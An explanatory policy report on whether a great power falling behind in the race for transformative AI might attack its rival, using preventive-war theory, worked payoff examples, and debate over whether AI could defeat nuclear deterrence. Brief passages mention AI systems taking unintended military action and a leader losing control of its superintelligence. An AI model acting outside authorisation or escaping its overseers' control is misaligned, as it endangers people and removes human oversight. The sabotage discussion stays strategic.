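# Great-power conflict before transformative AI: would a state that is falling behind attack, and what would follow?

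## The question, its terms and where the rivals stand

Advanced AI may shift military and economic power between states, perhaps quickly. There is a small literature in international relations and AI policy on what a great power would do if it expected to lose from such a shift. Such a state might sabotage its rival's AI projects, bomb them, fight over the supply of computer chips, or rush its own programme with little care for safety. Nearly all of this writing is about the United States and China, both of which have nuclear weapons.

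Suppose an intelligence service reports that a rival country's best laboratory has handed most of its research to its own AI systems and now builds a new model in weeks instead of months. The analysts think that within half a year those systems may be improving themselves faster than anyone outside can follow, but they also think they may be wrong, because much of the report relies on one engineer. The head of government can wait, and perhaps face a rival that no longer needs to bargain. She can tell her own laboratories to skip their safety tests to catch up. She can try to steal the models, corrupt their training, or fire missiles at the data centres, though the rival can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Or she can offer a deal, which the rival may have no reason to honour a year later.

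No government has yet faced this choice, but policy analysts have begun to plan for it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats the months when one state is close to a breakthrough as a separate phase of the competition. It recommends that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China, so the government in the example could as easily be American as Chinese. CNAS also warns that the breakthrough may be neither sudden nor observable, in which case no leader would get a report as clear as the one in the example.

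### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as capable humans, though the exact standard varies. CNAS requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require AI to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. A system might meet the lower standard years before the higher one, so two governments could read the same test results and disagree about whether a rival had reached AGI.

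Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Transformative AI is a looser idea because it is defined by its effects. It means AI that changes economies and power on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, however general it is. The term might cover a system that only designs weapons and factories, but not an AGI that is too expensive to run widely.

An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins when AI does much of the work of improving AI. Each system helps to build a better one, which is also better at AI research. Rendall and colleagues say the loop includes hardware as well as software, since AI could also design better chips and speed up their manufacture. They think coding agents' current role in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of this process. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, in which more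 than half of the participants gave at least even odds that technological progress would be over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even a brilliant idea must still go through procurement and production, which take time.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Much of the case for a late attack depends on this concept. If AGI brought only faster growth and better software, a rival would have reason to compete hard but little reason to risk a nuclear war. CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically bring such an advantage, because the state that had it would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a bearable cost, and sometimes the attempt would fail. But a rival's decision to attack depends on what it believes, so "leader"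 and "laggard" here mean the states that see themselves as ahead and behind.

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects to be in a weaker position later. In June 1981, for example, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Iraq was not about to strike Israel, but the Israeli government feared what Iraq might do with a bomb some years later. A pre-emptive attack is one made against an enemy that seems about to strike. The usual example is June 1967, when Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai, although historians still dispute whether Egypt meant to attack. Bombing a data centre to stop a training run would be preventive, because the data centre poses no immediate threat. An intelligence explosion could make the distinction less clear. A state that believed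 its deterrent would be worthless in three months would feel much of the time pressure of pre-emption, even if no enemy forces were moving.

### What an AI programme consists of

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips (Barnett and Scher, 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*), and Taiwan produces a large share of the world's supply. The processing power these chips provide for training and running models is called compute. A government can slow a rival without attacking, by withholding compute. Chinese companies had rented compute from data centres elsewhere in Asia, and the US Department of Commerce tightened the rules on such rentals in 2026. The Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, then reportedly delayed its planned releases because it was short of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.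 DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, is moving its software to Huawei chips.

The chips sit in data centres, which are large buildings at fixed locations that need heavy cooling and a great deal of power. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks this advantage matters less than people suppose (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and surplus power cannot make up for missing chips and memory. Power supply also matters to an attacker, because cutting it would shut down a data centre even if the building itself were well guarded.

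A trained model is a file of weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and anyone who copies the file can run the model on their own chips. Laboratories also have algorithmic secrets, the methods that let one laboratory get more than another out of the same compute. Stealing either helps the thief catch up, but the owner still has both and can keep working. A rival can also gain capability without breaking in, through distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

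Researchers are the hardest part to replace, and they can take their knowledge of the methods with them when they leave. So far few have moved to China. Qian notes that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as the American developer Anthropic.

The targets a state that is falling behind would choose depend on its aim. To catch up, it would try to obtain the leader's model weights, methods and people. To stop the leader, it would have to reach the chips, buildings or power supply, or sabotage the training itself. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal to deter any bid for sole control of superintelligence by threatening sabotage, assumes that rivals can stop the leader in this way. Barnett and Scher think rivals can probably see and reach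 each other's projects today because training needs so many chips in one programme, but that this could change.

### How the worry arose

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to reach superintelligence might pull so far ahead that it could shape the world's future alone. His term for such a lead, "decisive strategic advantage", became standard. Rendall and colleagues also cite the book for the claims that states have historically turned to preventive war when they feared a rival's decisive advantage, and that the temptation would be strongest if the rival's AI were visibly in an intelligence explosion. In 2014 these ideas concerned an unspecified future, and no company had an AI system that would have worried a military commander.

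Ten years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that added specific dates and countries to the argument. He expected AGI within a few years and superintelligence soon after, thought that superintelligence might neutralise a nuclear deterrent, and titled one essay "The Free World Must Prevail". Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a scenario they call a US National Project, in which Washington races to build advanced AI and to control its development everywhere. They trace this scenario to Aschenbrenner and to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

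In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up the proposal. It recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. The comparison is awkward because secrecy helped the wartime project succeed, while the commission made its recommendation in a public report that Beijing could read.

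Critics of racing have since made the risk of war part of their case. Rendall and colleagues list three dangers: the rival may still win, the race may start a war, and the winner may lose control of what it has built. Barnett and Scher, who favour an international halt to frontier AI, rate the risk of war as high both in the National Project scenario and in a world where states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. They based these ratings on judgement rather than calculation.

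### How far apart the United States and China are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The data end in December 2025.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the US frontier on an aggregate measure, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported. In July CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, which implies a lag of six months. CAISI belongs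 to the government of one of the two rivals, but its estimates are consistent with Epoch's.

The press has reported much smaller gaps. Caixin Global (2026) cited an estimate from Stanford's AI Index that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. The 3% figure compares a DeepSeek model's score of 81.1 with an Anthropic model's 83.4 on a single benchmark, LiveBench. Such percentages are a poor guide to how long the laggard would need to catch up, because strong models get similar scores on a test that most of them nearly pass.

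The gap looks quite different on a broader set of tests. In the latest results, from late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Tom's Hardware, which reported the scores, notes that a recent change in the firm's method slightly lowered Chinese models' scores. The article also mentions a lag of up to nine months, but that is a projection of what curbs on chips and distillation may do. Rankings on the index change quickly. An earlier Kimi model fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September. The best-supported estimate for 2026 is a lag of six to eight months in general capability, which may have grown towards the end of the year.

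Either state might use AI to sabotage the other's AI, so skill at cyberattack also matters. Barry's analysis for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares models that anyone can download with closed models. The best downloadable model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In July, British and American government testers had Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The network had no defenders, so the test shows which model is ahead but not what either could do to a guarded laboratory.

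Chinese companies have stayed in the contest despite a seven-month lag at the present pace of progress, but the same lag could matter much more in an intelligence explosion. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps scaling. At ten times the usual speed, a rival seven months behind would trail by what is now nearly six years of progress. The published comparisons also cover models that companies have released or opened to testers, while an intelligence explosion would start inside a laboratory, on systems that outsiders had not yet measured.

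Governments may not act on the measured gap. When Qian asked people in Washington how large an American lead would be large enough, nobody had a clear answer, and many spoke as if China were about to win. She thinks this is because they habitually mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for usable capability. If she is right, a government can feel the fear that theorists usually attribute to the lagging state even when every index shows its country ahead.

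### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and no state has gone to war to stop one. CNAS calls its method "informed speculation". It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, then reasons from the history of US-China rivalry. Most of the literature uses a similar method.

Theories of preventive war explain why a state might fight over a future shift in power. Scholars based them on armies, industries and populations, and Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Historical cases such as Osirak show what governments did when a rival was close to acquiring a new weapon. But those governments knew what a nuclear bomb was, whereas a cabinet today may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, which would make an early attack less likely. Mathematical models of races can show which assumptions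 lead competitors to cut corners on safety, but those assumptions still need support.

Engineers and nuclear strategists can say much about whether a strike would disable a data centre or whether submarines could stay hidden, but only for machines that already exist. Wargames record what experienced officials choose in simulated crises. What governments say and do comes closest to direct evidence, but it needs careful reading, because a state planning sabotage would be unlikely to announce it and a state trying to deter a rival might threaten more than it intended to do. Governments' open actions so far include American limits on chips and rented compute, which slow a rival's programme without destroying any of it.

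## Why a state that is falling behind might attack: the theory of preventive war

War destroys lives and wealth that both sides could have kept, so two governments that roughly agree on who would win should do better by settling. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 20 by fighting. War is then worth 30 to each side (half of 100, minus the 20 lost), so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 30. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments that can work this out still sometimes fight.

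Part of his answer was that a government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does and has a reason to exaggerate both, so the two may never agree on what a war would bring. He also considered prizes that are hard to divide, though he thought governments could usually solve this by trading one issue against another. The explanation that matters most for AI is the commitment problem, in which a state that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now not to use that strength. This explanation applies even if both sides know everything and the prize can be divided perfectly.

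Suppose the same two states agree to split the prize evenly and permanently, and a year later one of them has become much stronger. It can demand a larger share by threatening a war that it would probably win, and the weaker state will have to give way. The rising state may have sincerely promised not to do this, but no court or police force can make it keep the promise, and the ministers who made it may have left office. The declining state can foresee this. In Fearon's account, it attacks early because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, and it may do so even if it is sure that its rival would never attack.

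A state ahead in AI could offer a worried rival benefits such as advanced chips, access to its models or a share of the profits, but it could withdraw any of these once it no longer needed the rival's consent. Handing over the model weights would be harder to undo, but it would give away the lead. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might itself help countries make binding commitments. That help might come too late, because the state that is behind has to decide whether to attack before AGI exists, or at least before it can trust an AGI that the leading state built.

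### A worked example

Suppose the disputed prize is worth 1 each year. The laggard wins a war with probability p1 if it fights now, and p2 if it fights next year, after AI has shifted the balance. The winner keeps the whole prize for good. War reduces the laggard's payoff by c every year from then on, so c measures the damage as a share of the prize's value. The discount factor d is the value today of one unit received next year. Holding the whole prize for ever is worth 1/(1 − d), which is 10 when d = 0.9.

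Attacking now is worth (p1 − c)/(1 − d) to the laggard. If it waits, the most that the leader can offer this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year the leader need offer only what the laggard could get by fighting then. That is p2 − c a year, or nothing if war would cost the laggard more than it could expect to win. Seen from today, those later years are worth d × max(0, p2 − c)/(1 − d). So the laggard prefers attack to the best possible offer when

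(p1 − c)/(1 − d) > 1 + d × max(0, p2 − c)/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives

p1 − c > (1 − d) + d × max(0, p2 − c)

The left side is the yearly return from war. On the right, 1 − d is this year's concession spread over all the years to come. The last term is the yearly return from peace after the shift, discounted because it starts a year late.

The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI. If d is 0.9, p1 is 0.5, p2 is 0.1 and war costs 0.2, attacking is worth 3 to the laggard. Waiting is worth only 1, because after the shift the laggard could not profitably fight and would get nothing. It therefore attacks, and would do so at any cost below 0.4. Both states would do better with an even split for ever, which would be worth 5 to each, against 3 from war if the leader bears the same cost. But the leader cannot commit itself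 to the split.

If p2 is instead 0.45, waiting is worth 3.25 at a war cost of 0.2, and the laggard accepts the offer. It never attacks, however low the war cost. Even at a war cost of zero, war would be worth 5 and waiting 5.05.

### When a shift in power is dangerous

Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the danger comes from shifts in power that are both large and rapid. The leader can concede at most the whole prize in any one period, so if the laggard's prospects fall by more than that in the same period, no offer is enough to prevent an attack. If the same fall from 0.5 to 0.1 is spread evenly over ten years, the leader can spread its concessions out too, and can keep the peace without ever conceding more than 86% of that year's prize.

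A faster shift in power also raises the discount factor, because each period is shorter. If 0.9 is right for a year, the figure for a month is about 0.99. A fall from 0.5 to 0.45 over a year gave the laggard no reason to fight. If the same fall takes a month, the laggard attacks at any cost of war below 0.49, because having the whole prize for one month would not make up for a permanent loss. An intelligence explosion would therefore be dangerous partly because it leaves so little time to buy off the laggard.

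In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argued that the state that starts a major war is typically a dominant military power that expects a deep and unavoidable decline. He added that in a contest between two great powers, a state that is merely equal or slightly weaker may also attack. A state that is already weak gains little by fighting. In the worked example, a state whose chances are about to fall from 0.9 to 0.5 attacks at any cost below 0.8, while a state whose chances are about to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 attacks only at a cost below 0.4, even though both decline by the same amount. Copeland also thought that declining powers often begin with hard-line policies and crises that raise the risk of war, rather than with a decision to fight.

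| Situation (illustrative) | p1 | p2 | d | Attacks if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift within a year | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Small shift within a year | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.9 | never attacks |
| Small shift within a month | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Dominant state about to lose its dominance | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The shift in power described so far is outside both states' control, as uneven economic growth might be. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro pointed out in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large, rapid shifts come from a state's decision to arm. If its rival can see that decision being made, peace should hold, because the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming. MAIM relies on similar reasoning.

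The problem begins when a state can arm in secret. It may hope to finish arming before its rival can stop it, and the rival, knowing this, may attack on suspicion alone. Debs and Monteiro found that the more effective a preventive war would be, the more likely it is to be fought against a state that was not arming. The prospect of a very effective attack deters most states from arming, but it also makes a suspicious rival more willing to attack on weak evidence. They illustrated this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

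AI fits this account well, because a satellite image can show a data centre but not whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a system that improves itself. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. Debs and Monteiro's reasoning implies that the ambiguity would be dangerous even if neither side were close to AGI.

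### What would have to be true of AI

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, applies this theory to AI. Burdette and Demelash define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They assume rapid progress towards it and ask what the political consequences would be. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes in the newsletter *Import AI 430*.

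The first is the kind of shift in power that leaders expect. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for getting there first. Clark notes that the pressure to attack falls if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because the laggard can then expect to catch up. How long the leader's advantage lasts also matters a good deal. In the worked example, with a war cost of 0.2, a laggard that expects to be powerless for two years and then recover its old strength would wait, but one that expects to be powerless for three years would attack. Much would therefore depend on whether the leader could use a short period of dominance to make itself permanently safe from challenge.

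They also ask how effective the available preventive strategies are. This is p1, but "winning" has to mean stopping the leader's programme, or at least removing its lead. If an attack delayed the leader by six months, the lagging state would face the same decision again, against a rival that had moved its chips and strengthened its defences.

Strategies differ in how much they would harm the attacker as well as in how well they would work, and the more effective ones tend to do the attacker more harm. Corrupting a training run might do the attacker little harm and provoke only a protest, but the laboratory could restore a saved copy of the model. Missiles would do more lasting damage to a building, but they would be an unmistakable act of war. A state that is falling behind needs at least one method that is effective enough and whose consequences it can accept.

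The last variable is whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. Burdette and Demelash include here both the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands and the fear that it would start a war. The worked example makes the harsh assumption that the leader takes everything it can as soon as it can. A laggard would have less reason to fight if it expected better treatment than this, and more if it expected worse. Suppose it considered living under the leader's domination worse than getting nothing, by as much as getting the whole prize is better than getting nothing. Its stake would then double, as would the highest cost of war it would accept, from 0.4 to 0.8. The RAND researchers' most dangerous case is of this kind, with leaders who expect to be "at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction" and who also believe that force could prevent this without starting a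 general war.

A high value on one variable does not make up for a very low value on another. For example, even a terrifying shift in power gives a state no reason to attack if the attack cannot work. This helps to explain why Burdette and Demelash, after working through three scenarios, judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. The later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same judgement but refers to preventive "attacks" where the earlier version referred to preventive wars. The low estimate applies to war and not to covert sabotage, which is also a preventive attack.

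They also think a state is relatively more likely to attack preventively to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The attacker would then be a leader trying to keep a laggard from catching up, whereas in the usual story a desperate laggard attacks a leader that is about to pull away. Copeland's argument and the table's figures for a dominant state also support this view. A state with the only AGI would probably have better means of attack and might fear retaliation less. It would also know from experience what AGI could do, while a laggard deciding whether to attack a rival's unfinished project would have to rely on forecasts.

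Burdette and three RAND colleagues later examined preventive war as one of six routes to a major war in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. The others include AI systems that take unintended military action and decision aids that give leaders faulty or very hawkish advice. According to RAND's summary, the four researchers think none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the risk further. The historical record on crises is a reasonable basis for this view. Nuclear deterrence is a weaker one when a rival might gain a decisive strategic advantage, because the state that is behind fears, rightly or wrongly, that AI will cancel its deterrent.

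In this framework, the decision to attack depends so heavily on leaders' beliefs that informing governments about AI becomes a risk. Clark sees a dilemma for people who work on AI policy. They would like leaders to understand how powerful the technology may become, but leaders who are convinced of it are the most likely to consider an attack. Conversely, Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI would meet many of the same obstacles that already make decisive victory between great powers so hard, and that if policymakers agree, preventive conflict should be unlikely.

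Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that progress on AI safety would not reduce the danger of preventive war, because the risk exists even if the AI does exactly what its owners want. A state that is falling behind might fear an obedient system more, since an AI that its makers could not control would be less useful to them as a weapon. They add that such risks could recur long after someone has built AGI.

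### The case that racing invites an attack

Strategists who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually say that the first state to build it will dominate all others. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this premise to argue against them. They adopt two assumptions from the case for racing without trying to prove them: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with survival. They then ask how a rival would behave if both were true.

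Superintelligence would give its first owner such an advantage only if it met two conditions. Military capability would have to jump very quickly, because other states could match a gradual improvement. The new capability would also have to undermine nuclear retaliation, which now protects weaker nuclear powers. A rival that understood this would see the American project as a threat to its existence and would have to act before the project was complete, because afterwards it could no longer deter anyone.

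Attacking the United States would also threaten the rival's existence. Katzke and Futerman accept that full nuclear retaliation would be about as bad for the attacker as American superintelligence. But retaliation on that scale would not be certain. A rival might think it could keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or perhaps small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories. If that were enough to remove the American lead, the rival might choose to risk escalation rather than accept near-certain permanent insecurity. On this view, non-nuclear options make an attack more likely because they seem less likely to provoke full nuclear retaliation.

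Tighter security would not solve the problem, because rivals that cannot steal the research have more reason to use force. If they can steal it, they keep pace and the United States gains little from the race. Extreme security would probably also mean doing the work in one place, which would make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

Katzke and Futerman find only three conditions under which a state could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of great-power war: its rivals are unaware of what superintelligence would mean, the state deceives them about its progress, or they are still hopeful enough of winning the race themselves that they don't attack.

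They dismiss unawareness as self-defeating, because the reason for racing was that rivals were racing too. That argument removes a justification for racing, but a race can begin without one. American companies have commercial reasons to build superintelligence whatever Beijing believes, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is obviously trying to build it first. An American lead could grow for some time while the Chinese leadership thought superintelligence far-fetched.

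Their case against deception is stronger. Electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would reveal a project of this size, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also expects China to follow American development closely and doubts that American security could prevent it. But detecting a project is easier than judging its progress. A laboratory might hide an algorithmic breakthrough for some months even if other states knew how many chips it had.

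The remaining reason for a laggard not to attack is hope that it can still win the AI race. In the worked example with a war cost of 0.2, suppose the laggard's chance of winning a later war will be 0.9 if it wins the AI race and 0.1 if it loses. If it is offered the whole prize this year, it will not attack as long as it thinks its chance of winning the race is at least about one in three. So a laggard can be well behind and still prefer to compete. But the leader would then face a real chance of losing, and Katzke and Futerman point out that in such a close race nobody could take the extra safety precautions that advocates of racing say a lead would allow.

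They conclude that the choice between racing and restraint is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Each state therefore prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to race if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does.

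It is less clear whether governments would see those payoffs. Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that puts the chance of losing control of its superintelligence at 10%, and the chance that China will build one if America does not at 20%. It considers both outcomes the worst possible, so it takes the smaller risk and builds. To change that decision, trust would have to lower the 20% estimate. The commitment problem also differs from a trust dilemma because it concerns what the other side will do once it is stronger, not what it will do now. An agreement to hold back would therefore have to stay verifiable and reversible for years, or the laggard's original fear would return.

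### Doubts about whether anyone would strike

Rendall and colleagues also oppose racing, but take a more hesitant view of preventive war. They start with leaders' disbelief in superintelligence. IAPS gives a reason to expect this disbelief particularly in China, where a larger share of influential people than in the United States appears to doubt that scaling up language models will lead to superintelligence.

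A government that doubts AI will be transformative is less likely to attack a rival to stop its development, but a visible intelligence explosion would probably end that doubt. The government might therefore become convinced only when it had weeks or months left to act, with no time to test its intelligence reports or negotiate. In that case, its earlier doubt would have made a late, hurried attack more likely.

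They also question whether an attack could eliminate a rival's AI programme at all, and find it unclear that cyberattacks would do so. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that without nuclear weapons neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. It also questions whether intelligence on a rival's progress could be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. In the worked example, a laggard whose chance of success is about to fall from 20% to 10% attacks only if its losses from war would be less than a tenth of the value of the prize. Poor odds are the simplest reason for a frightened government to do nothing, or to put its money into its own programme instead.

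The risk of nuclear war may also deter an attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. A training run kills nobody, and the same data centre may serve hospitals and schools. A president who proposed to bomb the data centre would have to persuade generals and allies that stopping the training run justified the risk of losing cities.

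How much this doubt matters depends on how bad the government thinks the alternative would be. Suppose the only drawback of attacking is the risk of nuclear war, and take the laggard that attacks if its expected loss from doing so is below 0.4 of the prize's value. If it thinks nuclear war would be ten times as bad as losing the whole prize, a 4% chance of escalation is enough to stop it. If it thinks the two are equally bad, which is close to what Katzke and Futerman assume, it would accept any risk up to 40%. Much of their disagreement with Rendall and colleagues is over how bad nuclear war would be compared with losing the prize. Neither paper can settle this, because no government has had to make that comparison about AI.

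Rendall and colleagues do not treat their own doubts as decisive. They note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that a state might do so again rather than accept a rival's decisive strategic advantage. They fault Aschenbrenner for apparently assuming that the United States could reach superintelligence without China launching a preventive war first. Misjudgement adds to the danger, because AI is so hard to measure that two governments could each enter a confrontation expecting to win. One of them might not know that the other had already compromised its systems.

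The Cuban case also suggests that a war over AI might begin without a decision to bomb a data centre. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which left room for bargaining but could have escalated at sea. Taiwan is the nearest equivalent today, because of its chip factories and because its disputed status already raises fears of war between China and the United States. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

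## Whether an AI lead could defeat a nuclear deterrent

In the theory of preventive war, a lagging state has the most reason to attack when it expects to become almost powerless. A state with nuclear weapons keeps a good deal of power, however far behind it falls, as long as it could still fire some of them after a surprise attack. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. The largest nuclear powers protect theirs by spreading warheads among submarines, missile trucks that can move and hide, bombers and underground silos. To dominate such a rival, a leader in AI would have to destroy nearly all of these weapons at once, shoot down whatever the rival fired back, or stop its commanders from ordering a launch.

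### How a lead might cancel the deterrent

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares a lead of a few years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, when the ground war lasted about 100 hours. He expects better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison supports his claim about conventional war better than his claim about deterrence.

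*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, describes similar routes: a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, the tracking of mobile launchers, much better missile defence, and a "fog-of-war machine" that would leave an opponent unable to see what was happening. It distinguishes a "strategic monopoly" from "subnuclear dominance", which means overwhelming superiority in every kind of conflict short of nuclear war. A state with subnuclear dominance would leave its rival's deterrent formally intact but win any conflict in which the rival was unwilling to use it.

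Some specialists who don't discuss superintelligence also take the threat to hidden weapons seriously. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, argue that new technologies could together allow constant tracking of submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, which would weaken deterrence and speed up an arms race. An OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), *AI and International Security*, describes one possible mechanism. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Superconducting sensors detect such disturbances exceptionally well, but they must be kept very cold. If AI helped chemists find a superconductor that works at higher temperatures, a navy could deploy these sensors much more widely. Nobody has confirmed such a discovery.

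Missile defence matters most in combination with a first strike. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a state with good defences could tolerate an imperfect attack, because it would only have to stop the missiles that survived. Suppose the victim has 500 warheads and the attack destroys 95% of them. A defence that stops 90% of the remaining 25 would let through two or three on average. Without the first strike, the same defence would let through 50. The prospect of losing two or three cities would still deter almost any government. But if the attack and the defence were each 99% effective, only five warheads would survive the attack, and there would be a 95% chance that none of them got through.

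### Why the deterrent might survive

In a chapter for the 2025 collection from Perry World House and RAND, James Fearon doubts that AI will enable anyone to defeat a nuclear deterrent. His theory of the commitment problem underlies much of the case for a late attack. He uses "AGI" for everything from current systems to superintelligence, so that his argument applies to all of them.

Fearon begins by noting that nuclear weapons allow a state to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's, and its economy is tiny compared with either of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, a determined great power could have conquered it. Today its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and America's thousands of extra warheads have not helped Washington make it disarm. If an enormous economic and military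 lead gives the United States so little control over North Korea, Fearon sees no reason why the wealth and weapons that AGI might bring would give it control over China.

He compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about what is at stake, and a government usually cares more about its own survival than a foreign power cares about overthrowing it.

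AGI could defeat a nuclear deterrent only through a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. In a first strike, the attacker would have to hit submarines, trucks, bombers and buried stores at the same moment, and thousands of separate steps would have to work the first time. Suppose there are 100 targets and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is 37%. If the chance for each target is 99.9%, the chance of destroying them all rises to 90%. The attacker would need a very large number of realistic trials to know whether its chance per target was 99% or 99.9%, and it could not hold any against an enemy who was trying to survive.

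The defender can also make the task harder. If each of 100 launchers has nine convincing decoys, the attacker has to destroy 1,000 objects. A computer cannot predict which routes a general will choose if he chooses them by tossing a coin in private. Submarines could patrol Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters cannot follow. To guard against cyberattack, a state can isolate its command networks and share random codes on paper. Even a successful attack on those networks would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

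Fearon thinks the obstacles to a perfect defence are even greater. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel partway round the Earth in orbit can change course unpredictably, and large numbers of them, mixed with decoys, would overwhelm the defender's computers. A state could also deliver a bomb without a missile. Russia, worried about American missile defence, has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances by itself. A desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

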